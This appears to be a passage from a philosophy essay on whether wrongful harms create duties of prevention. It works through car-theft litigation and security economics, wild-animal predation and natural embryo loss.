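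The trial court let the cities' negligence claims go ahead, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Ninth Circuit Seeks New York Court of Appeals’ Guidance*. It thought that the burden on the cities was foreseeable and that fitting anti-theft technology would be a relatively minor burden. This is essentially Kirby's argument about the car park lights. On appeal in June 2025, a divided court agreed that cities in Ohio and Wisconsin had sufficiently alleged a duty of ordinary care, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Kia, Hyundai Must Continue Defending Cities’ Negligence Claims* (2025). The appeals court was unsure about New York law and referred that question to the state's highest court.

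That court agreed to answer the question, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which represents businesses, urged the judges not to create a duty to guard against other people's crimes solely because those crimes are foreseeable. The Chamber lists the case as settled on 3 April 2026, before the judges had decided.

The companies had already settled separately with 36 attorneys general. Under that settlement, announced in December 2025, they will offer owners a free hardware fix, which they estimate could cost more than $500 million (Minnesota Attorney General, 2025). They must also put immobilisers in all future cars sold in the United States and pay up to $4.5 million (Dura, 2025, *Hyundai and Kia agree to repair millions of vehicles*). In September 2026 a federal appeals court revived insurers' claims against the South Korean parent companies (Santiago, 2026, *Appeals court reinstates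 insurer theft claims against Kia, Hyundai parents*). But the court ruled on whether the insurers could sue them in California, not on whether they had a duty to prevent theft.

A settlement doesn't show that the companies had such a duty, since people settle for many reasons. If they did have one, it seems to rest on their having made matters worse, by the test in *Tindall*. They could hardly be mere bystanders to the theft of cars they had designed. If they had never sold a car in America, most of their customers would have bought another make. Those cars would probably have been harder to steal, since the attorneys general described immobilisers as standard in the industry.

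But if we apply the test this broadly, too many people would count as responsible. Someone who sells a bicycle without a lock has also supplied something that can be stolen, and nobody thinks he is responsible if the bicycle is stolen. The case against the carmakers also requires that the cars were unusually easy to steal, that buyers couldn't easily tell, and that the remedy cost little compared with the harm.

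### Do thieves just go next door?

Whether anyone should have to fit a lock also depends on whether locks prevent theft or only move it to other targets. The European rule applied to new cars, so Jan van Ours and Ben Vollaard (2016), in *The Engine Immobiliser*, could test this by comparing Dutch theft rates for cars built in different years. They estimated that uniform use of immobilisers halved the risk of car theft on average between 1995 and 2008, after allowing for thieves who turned to older cars without them. Preventing a theft cost about €1,500, much less than the estimated cost of a stolen car to society.

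The same two economists studied the Dutch building rules in *Does Regulation of Built-in Security Reduce Crime?* (2011). The rules cut the yearly risk of burglary in newly built homes by about a quarter, from 1.1% to 0.8%. The economists found no sign that burglars had switched to stealing bicycles or breaking into cars, but couldn't rule out that some had moved to older houses.

The real reduction of 0.3 percentage points is smaller than that from the invented lock, which cut the risk from 2% to 1%. It prevents three burglaries a year in every thousand homes. A household with 10,000 at stake would save an expected 30 a year, compared with 100 from the invented lock. By the first view's reasoning, a stranger would rarely have a duty to pay for somebody else's burglar-resistant door, though it may be worth building one into a new house.

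Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, studied LoJack, a radio transmitter hidden in a car that helps police find the car if it is stolen. Nothing on the outside shows which cars have one, so thieves can't avoid them by choosing a different car. In large American cities, a rise of one percentage point in the share of cars with LoJack was associated with a fall of about 20% in car theft. That is a surprisingly large effect for so few cars, but the device also led police to the workshops where professional thieves dismantled stolen cars. Ayres and Levitt calculated that the people who paid for LoJack got less than a tenth of the benefit, and the rest went to everyone else in the city, who paid nothing for it.

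Keeping secret which cars have LoJack seems to matter. When Ford fitted it to certain models in some Mexican states, the public knew which cars had it. Marco Gonzalez-Navarro (2013) found in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* that thefts of those cars fell by about half, but that some of the thefts moved to states where the same models didn't have LoJack.

If the owner without an alarm fits a visible lock, she may protect herself partly by shifting the risk of theft to number 12. Few people would blame her, since number 12 has no right to have her stay an easy target, and the thief still decides where to go. A hidden transmitter would protect the whole town, so she has a better moral reason to buy one than to buy the lock, though the lock may do more for her. But a reason to benefit her neighbours isn't yet a duty to do so. If a city wants more transmitters, a subsidy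 would be fairer than leaving the most conscientious drivers to pay for them.

### Where the duties come from

Each person below could have made an offence or an accident less likely. The table lists what the law required of them and why.

| Person | Duty to protect others? | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| Decorator who leaves a client's door unlocked | Yes | Undertaking, and creation of the risk |
| Architect who unlocks a cinema | Arguably | Creation of the risk |
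| Council with an insecure building | No | None: it had done nothing |
| Owner of the dark car park | No | Low cost was not enough |
| New Hampshire landlord | Only for known defects he is responsible for and security he has taken on | Creation of the risk, or undertaking |
| Californian therapist | Yes | Special tie to a dangerous patient |
| Police who leave black ice unmarked | None in negligence | They had not knowingly displaced a rescuer |
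| French or Spanish bystander | Yes, for grave offences or attacks on people | Low cost, with a great deal at stake |
| European carmaker or Dutch builder | Yes, by regulation | Low cost compared with the benefit to everyone |

The low cost of prevention creates a duty only in the last two rows, and legislators imposed those duties, not judges working from precedent. That may be because a parliament can specify exactly which offences or locks a duty covers, whereas Gleeson would have had to invent a time when the lights could go off.

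The wrongness of theft doesn't appear in the right-hand column. To check that these duties don't depend on it anyway, we can replace each wrongdoer with bad weather. A decorator who leaves the front door open in a storm should pay for the ruined carpet. A landlord who promised to maintain the windows must keep out the rain as well as burglars, and the French bystander must help a swimmer whether or not anyone pushed him in. No weather case closely matches the therapist's duty, but a doctor must warn a patient whose medicine makes it dangerous to drive, even though neither doctor nor patient has done anything wrong.

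## Predators and embryo loss: using the inference against a prohibition

People usually use the inference to argue that someone ought to help. A critic can also use it in reverse, to argue that an act isn't wrong because nobody has to prevent it:

1. If it is wrong to do X, others have a duty to prevent X.
2. Others have no duty to prevent X.
3. So it is not wrong to do X.

This is a reductio ad absurdum, which rejects a claim because it has an absurd consequence. The argument is valid, but its first premise is the inference from a duty not to cause harm to a duty to prevent it, so anyone who rejects that inference can accept the second premise and keep the prohibition. If X is theft, the same argument would show that stealing is permissible, since a neighbour has no duty to buy an alarm for the house across the road. We are far more certain that theft is wrong than that the first premise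 is true, so we should give up the premise.

Critics have used similar arguments against two more disputed prohibitions, on killing animals and on destroying human embryos. Most of the deaths that people fail to prevent in these cases have natural causes, so the critics need a broader first premise, that if it is wrong to kill a certain kind of being, others must save such beings from death whatever the cause.

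### The lioness and the zebra

Sözmen (2013), in *Harm in the Wild*, quotes an influential version of the argument about predators by S. F. Sapontzis. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose people had to relieve avoidable animal suffering.
2. Animals suffer when other animals prey on them.
3. So people would have to prevent predation.
4. But such a duty would be absurd.
5. So people do not have to relieve avoidable animal suffering.

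Famine, disease and natural disasters also make animals suffer, so Sözmen extends the argument to them.

This version starts from a duty to help, so it doesn't use the inference. Even if it succeeds, it doesn't count against the prohibition on harming animals. To attack the prohibition, a critic has to add that a duty not to kill animals implies a duty to save them.

Mark Sagoff and Carl Cohen both use rights to connect a duty not to harm animals with a duty to protect them from harm, according to *Animals, Predators, the Right to Life, and the Duty to Save Lives* (Simmons 2009). Sagoff argues that if animals have basic rights in the sense that people do, society has to satisfy those rights, not just refrain from violating them. It might then have to turn national parks into farms, heat animals' dens and stock birdhouses with soya protein that looks and smells like worms. Cohen imagines a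 lioness hunting a baby zebra. Most of us think we needn't stop her, but that we would have to if she were hunting a human baby. Cohen argues that this is because the human baby has a right to life and the zebra doesn't.

Sözmen thinks that preventing predation seems absurd partly because people picture cases like someone diving into the ocean to keep big fish from eating little ones. People already rescue individual animals from drowning and starvation, and hardly anyone finds this strange.

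### Predators have no duties

Tom Regan, a philosopher who defended animal rights, replied that a wolf can't violate a sheep's rights. Wolves can't weigh reasons impartially, so they aren't moral agents and have no duties to break. Regan thought that we have a pro tanto duty to assist animals when someone violates their rights, which covers a sheep that a person is mistreating but not one that a wolf is chasing.

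Regan's reply would succeed if the duty to prevent harm depended on the attack being wrong. But as Simmons points out, the lioness does nothing wrong when she attacks a human baby either, and we would still have to save the baby. Doggett's tiger raised the same problem.

In a later preface, Regan suggested that wild animals can generally look after themselves, and that we respect this competence by letting them be, whereas a human child needs our help to survive. Simmons answers that most human adults are competent too, but we still help them when lions attack. McMahan, in *The Moral Problem of Predation* (2015), adds that in some species only about 1% of those born reach adulthood, which weakens the claim that they can look after themselves. He compares leaving prey alone with staying out of Rwanda in 1994 out of respect for its people's self-determination, which is a poor reason to stand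 back while one group exterminates another.

### When we have to save a life

Simmons answers instead that the right to life gives us a strong duty not to kill, but that whether we have to save someone also depends on other facts. If one person is drowning in one lake and ten in the next, and you can reach only one of the lakes, you should go to the ten. You then have no duty to save the one, but he still has a right to life, and you may not kill him even to save the ten. So the zebra may have a right to life even if we have no duty to save it.

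Simmons thinks the ecological consequences are decisive in the zebra's case. If we stopped predators from hunting, they would starve, their prey would multiply and strip the vegetation, and other species would suffer. Protecting people from lions has no such effect, because lions don't depend on people for food. Protecting dogs or farm animals doesn't either, and Simmons thinks we generally should protect them from predators. If so, the relevant difference isn't that humans have rights and animals don't.

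Cohen could reply that chasing one lioness away from one zebra wouldn't ruin an ecosystem. Simmons accepts that we could safely save a few animals, but says that humans should come first because life has greater value for most of them. That doesn't help here, since no human in the example needs saving. Sözmen also cites Charles Fink, who challenges such rankings by asking whether we would have no duty to protect people from carnivorous aliens whose lives were worth more than ours. A better reply to Cohen is that the lioness has to eat and will probably hunt another zebra, so saving this one may only mean that another dies.

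In a footnote, Simmons raises the harder question of why ecology and numbers should affect our duty to save lives but not our duty not to kill. He suspects the answer lies in the difference between causing and allowing harm. As with the neighbour and the thief, anyone who thinks the two are morally equivalent can't use that answer, because whatever excuses them from saving the zebra would also excuse shooting it.

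### Would intervention work?

Simmons says that if someone found a way to stop predation on a large scale without causing an ecological catastrophe, this would suggest we had a duty to use it. In *Wild Animal Suffering is Intractable* (2018), Delon and Purves accept a similar condition but argue that nobody can meet it for the foreseeable future.

Delon and Purves examine two proposals. One is to edit the genes of species that produce many young, most of which die early, so that they have fewer. In one study of wall lizards, only 48 of 194 reached sexual maturity. The other is to alter predators so that they eat plants. But a species that has fewer young recovers less easily from disease or habitat loss, and if it dies out, the animals that eat it may starve. Plant-eating lions might compete with zebras for food, and they might go on hunting anyway, as well-fed cats do. Delon and Purves conclude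 that we have no reason to expect such interventions to reduce suffering rather than increase it. They add that altering these species would harm some animals, whereas leaving them alone only allows harm.

They have no objection to freeing a deer from a fence. *Wild Animal Suffering Is Not Intractable* (2026) defends going further, with precautions. As the University of Fribourg (2026) summarises the argument, we can justify intervening despite incomplete knowledge if the benefit to animals is large and the ecological risk relatively small.

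These practical objections help the defender of animals answer the reductio. Nobody has a duty to prevent deaths, human or animal, when trying would only cause more of them. So the critic's first premise is plausible only if it is limited to deaths that we can prevent safely. But then the fact that we have no duty to protect zebras from lions today doesn't show that killing animals is permissible. The critic has to claim that we would have no duty to protect zebras even if doing so were safe and easy, and that is much less obvious.

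### Accepting the conclusion

McMahan denies that it would be absurd to protect prey from predators. Like people who hold the first view, he thinks that because suffering is bad, anyone who can prevent it has a reason to do so. He cites Martha Nussbaum's remark that a painful death is just as bad for a gazelle when a tiger inflicts it as when a person does. He gives little weight to the fact that most people find ending predation preposterous, since white people in the American South once agreed that slavery was acceptable.

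He argues only that we have a strong moral reason to reduce predation, not that we are obligated to. He thinks our reason not to cause suffering is generally stronger than our reason to prevent it, and he accepts that almost any attempt to reduce predation now would risk making things worse.

Some decisions can't wait for better science, though. Only a few hundred Siberian tigers remained when McMahan wrote, and any effect their decline would have on the forests had already occurred. People could let them die out or reintroduce them across their old range, where they would kill other animals for generations. On an island in Lake Superior, inbreeding was wiping out the wolves, and three ecologists wanted to bring in more wolves to control the moose. McMahan would rather sterilise some of the moose, once there is a safe way to do it.

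According to Delon and Purves, Oscar Horta, another philosopher who supports helping wild animals, also accepts that an intervention must not make matters worse. *Animal Ethics in the Wild* (2022) argues that feasibility depends partly on whether people try, so we should also ask whether we have reason to develop the means to help. For anyone persuaded by these arguments, the reductio fails at step 4.

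### The Scourge

Ord (2008), in *The scourge*, makes a similar argument about embryos. Secular Pro-Life's *Pro-Choice Thought Experiment*, by a group that opposes abortion, reproduces his opening story about a terrible new disease. Before the disease, 55 million people died each year. It kills 200 million more and reduces life expectancy from 78 to 29. The disease turns out to be natural embryo loss, and Ord argues as follows:

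1. Suppose that embryos have the same moral status as adults from the moment of conception.
2. More than half of them die naturally before birth.
3. So natural embryo loss is one of the greatest problems of our time, and we must do almost everything in our power to prevent it.
4. Hardly anyone can accept that.
5. So we should give up the claim that embryos have this status.

Ord argues against the claim about embryos' moral status, which people use to oppose abortion, in vitro fertilisation and stem cell research. Someone who opposes these practices for a different reason could accept his whole argument.

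A cruder argument infers that embryos have low moral status from their high death rate. *Misjudging early embryo mortality in natural human reproduction* quotes Ronald Green, a professor of religion, who doubts that we should give much moral significance to "an entity with which nature is so wasteful". This is a bad argument because, as Blackshaw and Rodger (2019) note in *The Problem of Spontaneous Abortion*, more than half of all infants have died at some times and places, and nobody infers that those infants mattered less.

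### How many embryos die?

Ord estimates that 56% of embryos die within six weeks and 63% before birth. If *B* is the number of births and *p* is the share of embryos that die before birth, then *B* × *p* / (1 − *p*) embryos die. With 133 million births a year and *p* at 63%, that is 226 million deaths a year. Blackshaw and Rodger subtract about a third, because some pregnancies fail so early or so badly that an embryo may never have formed.

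The share of embryos that die before birth is uncertain. Tests can detect a pregnancy only from about the time the embryo implants in the womb, six or seven days after fertilisation, so earlier deaths are hard to count. In *Early embryo mortality in natural human reproduction*, Jarvis (2017) re-examined a widely cited estimate of 78%, which depended on guesses about factors such as how often couples have sex. He could get any result from 22% to 92% by changing four of the guesses by 25% and another by 10%. He reports that about 40–60% of embryos may die before birth, and considers figures of 70% or more exaggerated.

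The table applies the same calculation to Jarvis's range. It leaves out induced abortions.

| Share that die before birth | Deaths a year (millions) | After subtracting a third (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 89 | 59 |
| 50% | 133 | 89 |
| 60% | 200 | 133 |
| 63% (Ord) | 226 | 151 |

Even the lowest figure, 59 million, is slightly more than the 56.4 million people who died after birth in 2016. In a reply to his critics, Ord says he needs only the claim that an embryo's death is roughly as bad as an adult's. He had said that there are 30 times as many embryo deaths as cancer deaths. At the lowest figure there would be about eight times as many, which would still be a catastrophe if embryos were our moral equals.

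### Not killing and saving

An opponent of abortion might reply that full moral status protects embryos from being killed but doesn't require anyone to save them. According to Secular Pro-Life (2013), Ord answers that we then wouldn't have to save a drowning child either. This is a good answer to someone who denies all duties to save strangers. But people who hold the moderate form of the second view accept a duty to help, so they have to explain why it requires so little for embryos.

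Blackshaw and Rodger argue that most of these deaths are very hard to prevent. They attribute about 60% of natural losses to chromosomal abnormalities, which doctors can't currently treat in the womb. Using Ord's figures, they calculate that these abnormalities cause 44% of all deaths before birth and induced abortion causes 27%. Many separate causes account for the remaining 29%. They conclude that opponents of abortion can reasonably concentrate on abortion, because laws and attitudes can reduce it. Research on editing embryos' genes might eventually save some embryos that would otherwise die naturally, but it would probably involve destroying embryos, which opponents of abortion think is wrong even when it would save more.

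This justifies some of the neglect but probably not all of it. Smoking and drinking contribute to some of the remaining 29%, which comes to about 60 million deaths a year, more than the 56 million from abortion. On these figures, chromosomal abnormalities kill 91 million embryos a year. If an untreatable disease killed that many adults, governments would surely spend heavily on research. Blackshaw and Rodger agree that opponents of abortion have some duty to reduce miscarriage.

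They also argue that abortion is worse because it is killing. They compare killing a healthy newborn with letting a newborn die of an incurable chromosomal disorder. The first is obviously worse, but the cases differ both in whether the baby is killed and in whether it could have lived. And most people who campaign against abortion are bystanders. Thomas Pogge has observed that the distinction between killing and letting die doesn't seem to apply when a bystander chooses which deaths to prevent, since she kills nobody either way.

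Blackshaw and Rodger answer with another of Pogge's arguments. Citizens of a democracy help maintain its laws, so they share responsibility for the abortions those laws permit, much as Americans before 1860 shared responsibility for slavery even if they owned no slaves. If that is right, opponents of abortion have a special tie to the abortions in their own country, and their stronger duty to prevent them would come from that tie, not from the wrongness of abortion alone.

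### A child and a tray of embryos

One could also say that embryos have full moral status but that we have less reason to rescue them. Crummett (2022), in *Is Abortion the Only Issue?*, discusses a fire in which you can save either a child or a tray of many embryos. Most people would save the child. Opponents of abortion usually agree, but say this doesn't show that embryos aren't persons. They say we can have less reason to rescue an embryo even if it is a person, for example because it has no mental life to connect it with its future.

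This is probably the best reply to Ord, but it creates a problem for the many opponents of abortion who say that it should take priority over every other political issue because it kills so many people. Crummett points out that they can't easily combine this claim with the usual reply about the fire. If a large number of embryos doesn't outweigh one child in a fire, a large number of abortions doesn't automatically outweigh every other cause of death. They can still object to having an abortion, but their argument for making it the decisive issue in an election is much weaker. Ord adds that people who think an embryo's death is much less bad than an adult's should make that clear.

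### Two reasons not to shoot a deer

Suppose a vegetarian says it is wrong to shoot a deer because the deer would lose the rest of its life. A wolf deprives the deer of the same thing, so she has some reason to protect it from the wolf. If she can't explain what outweighs that reason, her position is inconsistent. An opponent of abortion who appeals only to how bad it is for an embryo to die faces the same challenge about miscarriage.

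People whose beliefs are inconsistent can resolve the conflict in more than one way. Cohen thinks the vegetarian should drop the idea that deer have a right to life, while McMahan thinks she should take the harm wolves do more seriously. Ord thinks opponents of abortion should abandon their claim about embryos. William Simkulet argues in *Cursed lamp* that if they keep the claim, they must redirect their efforts to preventing miscarriage.

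Another vegetarian says that deer aren't ours to kill. He accepts a constraint on what people may do to deer, so he can leave the wolf alone without contradicting himself. Someone who thinks that nobody may deliberately end an innocent human life can likewise oppose abortion without making it a priority to prevent miscarriage. A critic can still ask why either of them would rescue a drowning stranger but not a deer or an embryo. They will then have to explain when people owe help, but they can keep the constraint on killing whatever explanation they give.

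The two vegetarians might disagree about the island in Lake Superior. If the wolves disappear and the moose multiply until they starve, shooting some of the moose might spare the rest a slow death. The woman who objects to killing because of what the animal loses has to take shooting them seriously as an option. The man who thinks that animals aren't ours to kill has to rule it out, though he could still help to sterilise the moose.
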